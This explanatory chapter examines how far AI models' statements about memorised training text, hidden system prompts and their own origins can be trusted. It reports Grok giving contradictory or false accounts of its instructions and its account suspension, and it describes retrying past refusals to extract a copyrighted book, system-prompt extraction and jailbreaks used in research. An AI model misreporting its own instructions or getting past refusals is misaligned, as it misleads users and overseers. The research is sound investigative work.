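Weiss's ten outputs were good evidence that the text was not a fresh invention, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the software chose each token. Some software always chooses the most probable token, which makes the model give the same answer every time, whether the answer is memorised or invented. In that case, ten identical outputs are no stronger evidence than one.

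When tokens are sampled at random, identical responses across runs are stronger evidence that the model is reproducing existing text. Suppose a response is 1,000 tokens long and each token has a 99% chance of coming out the same in a second run. The whole response then has a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of coming out the same, or about 1 in 23,000. For nine further runs to have even a 40% chance of all matching the first, each token would need a chance of about 99.99%. Token probabilities are rarely that high throughout a long text that a model is composing for the first time.

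This argument is much weaker for short statements. A model could give the same wrong date or company name in every run, because a single strong association is enough to produce it.

If a model repeats a long text exactly, that can show that it has stored the words, but not who wrote them or whether they are true. The model might have memorised a fake "leaked system prompt" that somebody posted online, or a story about an AI with secret rules. A developer could also train a model on a decoy.

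The runs also have to come from separate conversations, because regenerating a response usually keeps any earlier draft or hint. Varying the wording of the request and the starting point in the text also helps. As a control, the investigator can ask in the same way for a section that does not exist. If the model produces an equally long and stable text for the invented section, the stability of the first text is little evidence that it was reproduced from training.

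Agreement between runs can also help an investigator reconstruct a document. The investigator keeps the wording that most runs share and marks passages where they differ as uncertain. This removes random slips but not errors the model makes every time. Nasr and colleagues found cases in which ChatGPT had merged two memorised texts, such as two software licences, into one. If a model merges texts the same way in every run, the reconstruction will include the error without marking it as uncertain.

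A text that a model outputs only once may still be real training data. Over 93% of the memorised strings that Nasr and colleagues recovered from ChatGPT appeared only once in all the output they collected, so discarding everything that did not repeat would have removed most of the real training data.

### What a match leaves open

A long match shows that the text, or a close copy of it, was in the training data, but usually not which copy. The seven largest models that Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested had all memorised the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Both contain famous quotations that many websites reproduce, so a model could have learned them without its developer having the book. For this reason, Ahmed and colleagues limit their claims to the passages they recovered, except where a model produced a whole book.

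Small differences between copies of a book can hint at which ones a model learned from. The Books3 copy of the first Harry Potter book has the British spelling "Mum", but Llama 3.1 70B sometimes wrote "Mom" when reproducing the text. Meta did train the model on Books3, so the model may have learned from an American copy as well, or it may have substituted the more common spelling.

The text may also have arrived through another model. Barbero and colleagues point out that if a model repeats its training data, anyone who trains a second model on its outputs is partly training on that data too. The second model could then reproduce a passage that its developer never collected.

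A reader also cannot tell from the words alone when the model learned them. Askell's statement, not the extracted text, established that Anthropic had used the document in supervised learning. Bought, licensed and pirated copies of a novel contain the same words, so a match cannot show whether the developer obtained the text lawfully. It also cannot show whether the developer chose the book deliberately or collected it along with millions of web pages.

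### When extraction fails

Failing to extract a text is very weak evidence that it was absent from training. OLMo 2 32B reproduced only 0.74% of the 50-token Wikipedia passages it had been trained on. If a passage has a 20% prior probability of being in the training data, one failure to extract it lowers that probability only to about 19.9%.

Whole books can be just as hard to detect. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who later sued the company. The model had at least a 1% chance of reproducing passages that made up 0.38% of *Sandman Slim* and 91% of the first Harry Potter book. Pythia 12B, an older and smaller open model, also trained on Books3, but the same measure gave only 0.40% for the Harry Potter book. Anyone who tested only Pythia might have concluded that the Harry Potter book was not in its training data.

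How much text can be recovered also depends on the method. Giving Llama 3.1 70B 800 tokens of context instead of 50 raised the recoverable share of *Beloved* from about 12.5% to nearly 80%. A refusal shows only that a safeguard worked on that occasion. GPT-4.1 refused to continue the Harry Potter book after the first chapter, but Ahmed and colleagues recovered more of it by starting again at each chapter and retrying after refusals.

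Some memorised text is too unlikely to appear for anyone to extract it by asking. With open models, researchers can calculate the probability of a passage without generating it. Cooper and colleagues (2026) did this for Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, using a later book by Brown to measure how predictable his prose is. By this comparison, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% of it would reliably appear within 100,000 attempts. A passage at the strictest threshold they calculated for any book would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to appear.

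Outsiders usually cannot make this calculation for commercial models, because developers rarely disclose the necessary probabilities. A developer that cites failed extraction attempts as proof that it never used a book is therefore relying on a test that could easily have missed the book.

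## Hidden instructions read back by the model

Unlike a text from its training, a system prompt is in the model's input, so the model can repeat it without having memorised it, even if somebody wrote the prompt an hour ago.

A statement like "These are my instructions" can meet Šekrst's second condition for testimony, because the instructions can be one of its causes. But models can also make up a plausible system prompt. Public collections of leaked prompts give them plenty of examples to imitate, and a request for hidden instructions implies that there are some. An investigator has to work out whether the model copied the text from its actual instructions or made it up.

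### Testing extraction on known prompts

In an early systematic study, *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) gave 11 models hidden prompts from a set of 853, tried to extract them, and compared each guess with the original. For GPT-4, 86% of the guesses contained at least nine-tenths of the prompt, and 63% contained every sentence exactly. The lowest rate by the looser standard was 68%, for Alpaca-7B, a small open model.

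Outsiders usually can't compare an extraction with the original prompt, so the researchers trained a second model to judge whether an extraction was genuine. It learned from 16,000 examples to estimate how much of the real prompt an extraction contained by comparing it with the results of other queries to the same service. Invented text should vary more between queries than copied text. When this model was at least 90% confident that an extraction was genuine, it was right more than 90% of the time for five of the tested models and 80% of the time for Alpaca-7B.

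That precision is less impressive because most of the guesses were right anyway. Every service tested also had a hidden prompt, so the results do not show how often a prompt that a model had wholly invented would pass the confidence score.

Zhang and colleagues also extracted a prompt from Claude 3 Sonnet and compared it with a version that Askell posted online. Separate extractions all lacked the same three sentences from the posted version and contained the same extra one, about not opening links or videos. Copying errors would probably vary more between extractions, and the researchers think Anthropic may have updated the prompt in the meantime.

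The date in the extracted text supports their view that the text was real. The posted version gave the current date as 4 March 2024, and the extracted one as Wednesday, 13 March 2024. According to the prompt, Claude's knowledge ended in August 2023, so the model almost certainly read the new date in its input. An operator can run a stronger version of this test by adding a random string to the prompt and checking whether that string appears in the extracted text.

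A failed extraction is little evidence that a service has no hidden instructions. When the researchers added a filter that blanked any answer sharing five consecutive tokens with the prompt, their basic method stopped working on GPT-4 altogether, although the prompt was still in place.

### A 100% success rate

More recent work reports even higher success rates, but by a weaker standard. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports extracting system prompts from all 41 models tested (12 closed, 23 open and 6 fine-tuned by the community). A single request was enough for 33 of them.

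The researchers counted an extraction as successful if a model's answers had an average similarity to one another of 0.7 or more. To measure similarity, they used software to represent the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers, then compared the lists. All 41 models passed at 0.7, but only 73% would have passed at 0.8 and 46% at 0.85.

Most of the extracted "prompts" were vague. The researchers classed 68% as basic identity and generic guidelines, 29% as detailed descriptions, and 2% (Grok alone) as word-for-word text. Their example of successful agreement is a pair of answers, scored at 0.891, in which a model names its developer, describes itself as helpful, safe and truthful, and declines harmful requests. But almost any assistant could write either answer from general knowledge, much as the Tulu model could list likely forbidden topics.

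Some of the models may not have had a system prompt. The researchers reached them through OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many companies' models, where developers usually write the system prompt themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 denied having a verbatim document, but the researchers counted it as a success because the model later described its principles consistently. They also counted GPT-5.2-Codex as a success after 11 turns, when it produced a template they had requested as a fictional example.

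An investigator could check for this by asking a model with an empty system prompt the same questions. If it gives much the same description, the content probably comes from training, and the description is not evidence of hidden instructions.

The study's evidence is much better for products that do have system prompts. The prompt it extracted from Grok scored 0.89 for similarity to the one xAI had published. For part of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the score was 0.94 against text others had recovered from the software itself. Google's Gemini CLI, whose prompt is in its public source code, scored 0.872, though OpenAI's Codex CLI scored only 0.671 by the same check.

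Zheng and colleagues also gave four leading models known system prompts and tried to extract them. Without any defence, the extracted prompts had an average similarity of 0.719 to the real ones. Opus 4.5 scored 0.600, although its answers in the main study had scored 0.874 for agreement with one another. The researchers had based the known prompts on the models' outputs in the main study, so a model that repeated its earlier answers instead of the prompt it was given could still have scored fairly well.

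The paper found a correlation of 0.94 between agreement and accuracy as conversations went on. It also acknowledges that when there is no real prompt to compare against, its score measures agreement, not accuracy.

Similarity scores can also miss a reversal of meaning. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) took an instruction for an assistant to read a user's calendar and summarise upcoming events, and rewrote it as an order to refuse. The reversed version scored 84 out of 100 on a common measure of shared wording and 96.7 on one meant to capture meaning. A version that kept the meaning but changed the wording and layout scored 27 and 87 on the same measures. They also found that extractions became less faithful as prompts grew longer and more structured, so a paraphrase of a long prompt may well omit an important "not".

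### Real text from the wrong place

A model can also copy a real prompt accurately and still mislead the reader about its own instructions. In July 2025, a user asked xAI's Grok 4 Heavy for its system prompt, and it replied that it couldn't show it. The user asked whether this was because the prompt contained "explicit instructions not to reveal it", and Grok answered "Yes".

In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison first reported this as a sign of new secrecy at xAI, then added two corrections. The text may have been missing because the prompt apparently contained formatting tags that the website failed to display. The "Yes", which the question had suggested, may therefore have been false. Another user did get Heavy to display a prompt, but Heavy can search the web, so it may have found and shown the published prompt of the regular Grok 4.

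Operators can also plant misleading text. *PSM* (2025), a study of defences against prompt extraction, tests one in which the operator puts a decoy prompt before the real one. A model that repeats the decoy is copying its input accurately, so getting the same text from repeated attempts would not expose the decoy. The investigator can instead test whether the extracted rules predict how the service behaves, especially where they require something unusual.

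### What Grok could know about its instructions

In May 2025, Grok's answers about baseball, video games and television began to include remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. When Fortune asked why, Grok's answer attributed the remarks to an "instruction I received from my creators at xAI". *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) printed the answer in full.

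Late on the day the article appeared, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot that replies to users on X, in a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Newsday (2025) reported that an employee had made the change, and that xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts and promising stricter review.

| Claim in Grok's answer | Could the model have read it in its prompt? | What xAI said |
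|---|---|---|
| It had an instruction about "white genocide" | Yes, while the instruction was there | The change required "a specific response on a political topic" |
| The instruction told it to accept the claim as real | Yes, while the instruction was there | xAI did not give the wording |
| The instruction came from its creators | Only if the prompt named the author | An employee made the change without authorisation |
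| The instruction overrode its usual attention to relevance | No | xAI did not explain how the change had this effect |

Grok was therefore right about the most important point before xAI confirmed it, but this does not prove that it was copying the instruction from its prompt. Its answer describes the problem as already fixed, and if xAI had removed the instruction by then, Grok could no longer read it. Grok might instead have repeated speculation from X, where people were already discussing a change to its prompt. It also soon gave users a different account, in which there had been no instruction and the cause was a fault in its training data. Someone who had only Grok's answers would have had no good reason to prefer either account.

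Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, reached a conclusion similar to xAI's without relying on Grok's explanation. She sent Grok a photograph from a dog show, asked "is this true?", and got an answer about white genocide. Chatbot answers normally vary, but Grok was making nearly identical points in reply to unrelated questions, so she told reporters that someone had "hard-coded" the response. This was good evidence of a deliberate change, but not of who made it or whether they had permission.

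### Why an instruction exists and what it causes

A system prompt rarely records why somebody wrote it. The reason for the February 2025 instruction about Musk and Trump came from Babuschkin, who said an employee had thought the change would help. If a prompt does include a reason, the model can copy that too, but it is only the reason the writer chose to give.

The effects of an instruction are also hard to infer from its text. In July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages, xAI looked for the cause with "multiple ablations and experiments", according to a company statement quoted in Willison (2025). An ablation removes one part of a system to see what changes. The company blamed several lines, including one telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and another telling it to reply "just like a human". None of the quoted lines mentions Jews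 or Hitler, so even a perfect copy of the prompt would not have shown which words were responsible.

A copy of the instructions also would not have shown that the lines were there by mistake. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that an update had unexpectedly brought back old instructions, which were live for 16 hours. Willison noticed that the line about political correctness was missing from the history of xAI's published prompts. An investigator who extracted that line and checked it against the published record might have wrongly dismissed it as invented.

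Odd behaviour does not always come from an instruction, either. That same month, users found that Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and Palestine, abortion or immigration. The Decoder reported that the official system prompt contained no instruction to consider Musk's opinions. The search records were good evidence of what the model did, but if the model had said "yes" when asked whether xAI told it to check Musk's views, that answer would have added very little.

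Outsiders can run some of these experiments if they have the prompt and access to the same model. They can send a set of questions many times both with and without the suspect line in the prompt, keeping everything else the same. If the behaviour appears only when the line is present, the line contributes to it. The result might still differ from what happened in the live service, which may also add search results, earlier posts or other material to the model's input.

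### The August suspension

When X suspended Grok's account on 11 August 2025, users asked the chatbot about the decision. Nobody has shown that Grok's input included information about it. Gizmodo (2025) counted at least three contradictory explanations from Grok. Amin (2025), in *Why Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Grok Was Suspended On X?*, reported that the explanations also conflicted across languages. According to Futurism's *Grok Me This*, Grok sometimes denied that the suspension had happened and called screenshots of it "fabricated".

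At most one of the conflicting explanations could be the whole truth, so Grok must have invented or borrowed some of them. X and Musk did not settle the matter either. Gizmodo reports that X vaguely cited "inappropriate posts", whereas Musk attributed the suspension to a mistake.

Grok also used its own earlier answers as evidence. The Hill's *Grok account briefly suspended on X* (2025) quotes a reply in which Grok correctly described the reason for its suspension as unclear because neither X nor xAI had given one. The reply added that "Grok itself" had blamed comments about Israel and the United States in posts that had since been deleted. Grok may have copied this explanation from real posts, but those posts were still only its guesses about why X had suspended it.

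## Claims about which company or model a system came from

A system prompt often includes the assistant's name. Without that information, a model generates a name based on its training, and sometimes that name belongs to a competitor's product. When another company's model generates "I am Claude, made by Anthropic", people tend to publish the response as proof that the company trained it on Claude's outputs.

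An identity slip is an answer in which a model gives another model's name or maker as its own. The claim is usually false, because the seller did build the model. The slip is still useful as a sample of the model's output, and the investigator has to work out how text containing the name reached the model.

### How a model can come to call itself Claude

The most innocent explanation for a model misidentifying itself is that it learned the name from web text. Pretraining text can include chatbot transcripts, as OLMo 2's did, and in some of these an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT or Claude. A model with no better information about its own name may give the one that usually appears in such conversations.

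Distillation can also teach a model to say it is Claude, probably by accident. A company that trains its model on millions of Claude's answers wants the reasoning and the code, but some of those answers contain Claude's name. If a filter misses a few of them, the model is trained on examples of an assistant introducing itself as Claude.

The prompt can also supply the name. A jailbreak may tell the model to play a rival assistant, a question may mention Anthropic, or a service between the user and the model may add instructions that the user never sees.

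When a product sold under another company's brand outputs "I am Claude", one possible explanation is that Claude wrote the answer. The company may be passing customers' questions to Claude and displaying the replies under its own brand. In that case the statement is true and the product is mislabeled.

If the name came from web text, the seller may have done nothing wrong. If the seller distilled Anthropic's model without permission, Anthropic would have a complaint against it. If the seller relayed customers' requests, those customers would have a complaint too, because their data went to a company they had not chosen.

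### Jailbreaks as a test for distillation

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, used jailbreaks to collect identity slips and treated a high rate of them as a sign of distillation. They listed facts about eight chat models, such as each model's name, developer and country. They asked 25 questions, in several languages, about who had built the model, where, and with which partners. An automated search put these questions inside jailbreaks, and GPT-4o mini judged the answers. The search kept the jailbreaks that produced contradictions and varied them to find more.

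The researchers calculated three scores, each a share of the attempts, with increasingly demanding definitions of a slip. They later added DeepSeek-R1 for comparison.

| Score | What counts as a slip | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | Any contradiction of the facts about the model | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Strict | A claim to be ChatGPT or Claude, or that OpenAI or Anthropic made it | 0.25 | 0.29 |
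| Hard | A slip that uses an identifying name when the prompt contained none | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The loose score includes answers that have little to do with distillation. For instance, DeepSeek-V3 sometimes answered as "Luna", a cosmic wanderer that no company had developed. Human checkers agreed with the judge on 78–90% of a sample of loose hits for four models, and on 96–100% of the strict hits.

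The drop from the strict score to the hard score matters more. Excluding prompts that contained identifying names removed about 72% of DeepSeek-V3's strict score and about 83% of R1's. Some of those prompts had told the model to play ChatGPT, and a model playing ChatGPT ought to say that OpenAI developed it. Most of the apparent evidence of distillation therefore came from prompts that could have supplied the answer.

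The remaining 7% is harder to dismiss. In one case, the researchers gave R1 a short science-fiction scene about an AI called John and then asked whether open-source contributors had helped develop it. The scene didn't mention OpenAI, but R1 answered that it was "an AI developed by OpenAI" and that its technology was proprietary. DeepSeek publishes R1's weights, so the second claim fits ChatGPT but not R1.

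If the hard score still divides by all attempts, it counts every prompt that contained a name as a failure, and the rate among prompts without one would be higher than 7%. The search was also designed to find jailbreaks that worked, so none of the scores estimates how often the model gives a wrong name in ordinary use. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some of their jailbreaks contain strong hints or role play, and call for a method made specifically for questions about identity.

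### A score that falls when training continues

Lee and colleagues also compared base models with the chat-tuned versions that the developers had made from them. The table gives the strict scores.

| Model | Base version | Chat-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.208 | 0.001 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.171 | 0.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.211 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.160 | 0.069 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.288 | 0.082 |

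They conclude that base models "show higher distillation degrees" than tuned ones. This can't be right if "distillation" means what a developer did in training, because anything that went into the base model is also part of the tuned model's history. Developers may even add another model's outputs during tuning, which would increase distillation while the score fell.

The scores are better read as a measure of whether a developer has taught the model its name. In web text, chatbots that name their maker often name OpenAI, so a base model tends to do the same. Fine-tuning on dialogues in which the assistant says "I am Qwen" replaces that answer. The paper describes this process for Qwen 2.5 7B, whose base version often called itself GPT.

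Lee and colleagues describe Microsoft's Phi-4 as a model designed for distillation from GPT, so a good test for distillation should give it a very high score. It did not get the highest score. Most of its answers said that it was developed by Microsoft, or by Microsoft together with OpenAI, and the judge did not count these as slips. The researchers think Microsoft had carefully chosen the training data about the model's identity, and a company that wanted to hide distillation could do the same.

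The slips by Qwen-Max-0919, a closed model from Alibaba, are more informative than the scores. Of its strict slips, 32% referred to Claude, whereas Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5 models mostly named GPT. If they had all learned names only from the same sort of web text, they should have made similar mistakes. Qwen-Max also tended to refuse the role play and then introduce itself as Claude, in wording very close to what Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced under the same jailbreak. Web pages contain refusals by Claude too, but a name combined with a characteristic way of refusing is better evidence about a model's training than the name alone.

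To test whether the models were inventing their answers, the researchers asked them who had developed "PersonGPT", a fictitious product that had appeared in jailbroken answers. Llama, Gemini and GPT models made up an answer, but the others, including Qwen and DeepSeek, did not. This is weak evidence against a general tendency to invent answers, but a model that doesn't make up facts about an unfamiliar product may still repeat a familiar sentence about itself.

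### What different outputs can rule out

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions, stopping as soon as a model gave a wrong answer about its identity. Seven models (25.93%) gave a wrong answer. The researchers attributed the errors to hallucination rather than copying because the confused models' outputs differed from those of the models they claimed to be.

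The researchers compared the models' outputs by giving them questions from a public dataset and counting how often each model used nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. Two versions of GPT-2 had very similar results. Models from different companies mostly differed more, which the researchers took to show that the models were distinct.

Such a difference is decent evidence against a renamed copy of ChatGPT, which should produce text similar to ChatGPT's. But it is little evidence about partial training on ChatGPT's outputs, because a small amount of copied text can make a model confidently misidentify itself while barely changing its general style. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 100,000 dialogues, of which 1,000 came from ChatGPT, and 20 of those include a line such as "I am ChatGPT". The 1,000 dialogues would barely change how many nouns the model uses. But if no other dialogue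 in the set mentions the assistant's name, all the examples that answer "Who are you?" give the same wrong answer.

Phi-4 again shows that a difference between two models' answers doesn't rule out that one was used to train the other. Microsoft used GPT models to train Phi-4, but its answers were still noticeably different from GPT-4o's. Lee and colleagues had a judge rate how closely models' answers resembled those of one version of GPT-4o, on a scale from 1 to 5. Another version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, Phi-4 scored 4.05, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 3.63.

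The measure also gave some odd results. DeepSeek's model resembled Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, and three models from three other companies resembled one another. When Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on other questions, models that had looked similar could look quite different. Because the results depend this much on the choice of questions, the measure is weak evidence for or against a claim about a model's origin.

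The argument has two further problems. First, the study assumed that developers were acting in good faith, and it gave using another provider's model under a false claim of ownership as an example of bad faith, so it could hardly have found such a case. Second, hallucination isn't really an alternative explanation to distillation, because a false "I am ChatGPT" is a hallucination wherever the model learned the sentence.

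The study's examples show that the company or model a system names may be weak evidence of its origin. When asked in Chinese whether Baidu had developed it, Google's Bard said yes and denied that Google had. GPT-4 called itself GPT-3, probably because much of its training text predated any writing about GPT-4.

Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, once appeared to say that OpenAI had developed it, and gave users a link to OpenAI's developer site. Some people suspected it was a rebranded ChatGPT. iFlytek denied this and said that developers commonly train on the same public data, which can include such links. By the time Li and colleagues tested Spark, it answered every question about its identity with the same correct introduction. This repair to its answers is not evidence of what iFlytek used in the original training.

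In the same study's survey of 208 people, about 30% thought the likely cause of such errors was that the model had plagiarised others, while 36% blamed wrong information in the training data.

### Wrong names without a jailbreak

A larger survey avoided the problem of jailbreaks that contain hints. The LessWrong post *Some models don’t identify with their official name* (2026) tested 102 models on plain questions such as "What is your name?", their Chinese translations, and greetings such as "hi". The author made 56 calls to each model through OpenRouter, with no system prompt, and left out 25 other models because every available provider added hidden instructions. One question did mention the model's real name and ask whether that was its identity, but if anything this should have encouraged the right answer.

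The post's introduction says that 36 models identified as a different model at least once, but its results section says 38. The figure of 38 is probably correct, since the post also says that 64 models were consistent, and 38 and 64 add up to 102.

DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale gave another identity 77% of the time, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 39%, and DeepSeek V3 16%. These figures include names that appeared only in a model's written reasoning. In one such passage, a DeepSeek model wrote that it should respond "As ChatGPT". Kimi K2.5 introduced itself as Claude in response to "hi", which is not a leading question.

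Counting the models that misidentified themselves at least once hides most of this variation, because it groups models that rarely do so with models that do so most of the time. If the calls were independent, a model that misidentified itself in 1% of calls would have a 43% chance of doing so at least once in 56 calls, and one that did so in 5% of calls would have a 94% chance.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the hardest case for the view that a slip proves distillation. Asked its name in Chinese, it answered that it was ChatGPT, developed by OpenAI. Asked in Chinese which company had developed it, it named DeepSeek. If such slips prove that Kimi was distilled from Claude, they also prove that Claude was distilled from both ChatGPT and DeepSeek. When a reader raised this possibility, another called it "Extremely unlikely" and pointed out that some models trained on text from before 2022 claim to be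 Siri or Alexa if they haven't been taught a name. Anthropic's training sources do include synthetic data from other models, so the slip is not a clear false positive. But Chinese web text about DeepSeek is a simpler explanation, and Claude's training on its own name may be weaker in Chinese than in English.

Some slips also included false details. Qwen3 Coder Flash called itself Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave its release date as April 2024, two months before Anthropic released that model. This error suggests that the model was putting together text about Claude. But an answer written by Claude could contain the same error, because models often get their own release dates wrong.

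Challenging a model about its name does not settle which company made it. When the author told Qwen3.5 Plus its real name, it agreed at once and withdrew its claim to come from Google. The correction was right, but the author had supplied it, so the model's agreement adds almost no evidence. Kimi K2.5 said it would be sceptical of such a correction, though not because it had proof that it was Claude.

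### Kimi and Claude in 2026

Kimi's slips drew attention because Anthropic accused its maker, Moonshot, of distillation at about the same time. According to the LessWrong post, Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Those totals are for all three companies combined, so they do not show Moonshot's share.

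The US government joined in on 22 July, a week after Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale and had obtained restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, notes that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had gone into K3. AI researchers disagreed about whether there was enough time between the two models' releases for Moonshot to have done this. The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reports that Moonshot had made no statement by 24 July and that Kratsios said the United States had intelligence to support the claim.

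China rejected the accusation. At a press conference on 23 July, the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China's progress in AI came from technological self-reliance and openness to cooperation, and that China opposed turning technology and trade into political tools. His reply, reported in the Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报) article *白宫官员指责月之暗面复制Anthropic模型 外交部回应* (2026), did not address how Moonshot had trained K3. In September the commerce ministry went further and said that US officials' claims of industrial-scale distillation had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

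On 10 September, Anthropic made a different and more specific allegation in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It says that Moonshot silently forwarded some Kimi users' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period, most of them to its Opus models. They came through 5,380 fraudulent accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic says that Moonshot also saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them to train its own models. In all, Anthropic attributes to Moonshot over 23 million exchanges between May and July.

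If this is true, some Kimi users were talking to Claude. A reply of "I am Claude" in one of those conversations would have been accurate, and it would not have been evidence about what Kimi's weights contained.

Anthropic describes a different arrangement at each company. It says DeepSeek looked for customers using outside programming tools and relayed selected customers' requests to Claude. Xiaomi, by Anthropic's account, replayed its users' saved sessions through Claude to create training data but did not give those users Claude's answers. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors, which would let it train on Claude's outputs without sending Claude requests. Alibaba allegedly made over 151 million exchanges with Claude and used the results in Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. These models are later than the Qwen-Max that called itself Claude in Lee and colleagues' tests, so the allegation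 makes their suspicion look more plausible but does not confirm it.

The September account does not support everything Kratsios said in July. Anthropic describes the campaigns as aimed at its Opus-class models and says only one distillation case involved Fable or a model of its class. The only company it describes as trying to distill Fable is Zhipu, which eventually gave up. Moonshot may have distilled Claude heavily without training K3 on Fable 5.

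Anthropic's evidence comes from its own account and traffic records, not from Kimi's statements about itself. These records are much better evidence than an identity slip, but outsiders can't inspect most of them. Tracing accounts to companies is also difficult because several companies used the same proxy services. Anthropic found that some accounts in a pool it attributes to Alibaba had therefore carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. It still attributes the campaigns with "high confidence".

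Every party has something to gain. Anthropic competes with Kimi and wants to stop others from copying its product cheaply. The White House wants to defend its restrictions on chips and on access to American models, and Beijing wants to protect its AI companies and their reputation. TMTPost's *Anthropic之恶* ("The Evil of Anthropic"), a Chinese commentary on the September report, argues that what Anthropic calls AI safety looks more and more like a business. These motives are a reason to ask for the records, but they don't make the allegations false.

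Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on the September report, and DeepSeek did not respond to a request sent outside office hours, according to the Taiwanese news report *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). Moonshot's silence is weak evidence, because a company facing regulators in two countries might refuse to comment whether or not it had relayed anything. 林 also reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Bloomberg that Anthropic uses distillation to improve its own models. He objected to distillation without permission, which he said lets competitors shorten their research and charge less.

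The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported in September that China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had sent sensitive user data to Claude. The regulator summoned all seven companies that Anthropic had named and questioned staff at Moonshot and DeepSeek. Stan (2026) wrote in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* on 22 September that the regulator had not decided on any penalty and that neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek had commented publicly.

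Anthropic's report prompted this investigation, so the decision to open it is not independent support, even though China had just rejected the American accusations. The findings could be independent support, because the regulator can demand Moonshot's own records. A finding that Moonshot had relayed requests would also go against Beijing's interest in defending its companies.

### Weighing the causes against one another

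An investigator who sees a slip has to compare several possible histories. The calculation works as it does for a single claim, except that each history has its own probability of producing the slip. In an invented example, an investigator starts with a 60% probability that the model learned Claude's name only from web text, 35% that the seller trained it on Claude's outputs, and 5% that the seller relays requests to Claude without having trained on the answers. For simplicity, the example leaves out sellers that both train on Claude's outputs and relay requests to it, though Anthropic alleges that Moonshot did both.

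| Illustrative observation | Probability if web text only | Probability if trained on Claude's outputs | Probability if relayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service says "Claude" after a jailbreak that mentions Claude | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| The service says "Claude" after a plain question | 5% | 20% | 60% |
| After a slip on a plain question, the downloaded weights also say "Claude" | 95% | 95% | 5% |
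| After both of these, the base version does not say "Claude" | 10% | 50% | 10% |

The jailbreak has no column because the columns are possible histories of the model, and the jailbreak raises the probability of the slip under all of them. The probability under relaying is below 100% because the seller could tell Claude to use the product's name or could edit the reply.

Multiplying each starting probability by the relevant figures, and then scaling the results so that they add up to 100%, gives these conclusions (rounded):

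| What the investigator has seen | Web text only | Trained on Claude's outputs | Relayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Slip after a jailbreak that mentions Claude | 55% | 39% | 6% |
| Slip after a plain question | 23% | 54% | 23% |
| The same, and the downloaded weights also slip | 30% | 69% | 2% |
| The same, but the downloaded weights do not slip | 4% | 10% | 85% |
| Plain slip, weights slip, base version does not | 8% | 92% | under 1% |

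A slip after a suggestive jailbreak hardly changes the probability of each explanation, while one after a plain question makes distillation more than twice as likely as either alternative. That result depends heavily on the starting estimate. An investigator who began with 10% for distillation and 85% for web text would put distillation at only 22% after the same plain-question slip.

The best way to tell relaying from the other causes is to run the published weights on a machine with no internet access, where the model cannot pass questions to Anthropic. If the company's service outputs "Claude" and the published weights never do under the same conditions, something outside those weights is responsible. The service might use a newer version of the model or a system prompt that mentions Claude, so the investigator would have to rule out both before concluding that it relays questions to Claude.

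Testing the downloaded weights locally doesn't help distinguish web text from distillation. Either cause would put the name in the weights, so the slip would recur in both cases. In the example, distillation is a little over twice as likely as web text before the local test, and the ratio is exactly the same afterwards.

Testing the base model can help with that distinction. If it already calls itself Claude, the name came from pretraining, where web text is a likely source. If only the tuned version does so, the name probably came from the smaller set of dialogues the company assembled for tuning, which is less likely to include Claude's answers by accident. This test isn't conclusive, since companies also tune on public collections of chatbot conversations, and some include synthetic text in pretraining. Stronger evidence would be the model reproducing a distinctive passage that Claude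 produces and the web does not contain, the company's own data records, or a statistical test of where the model came from.

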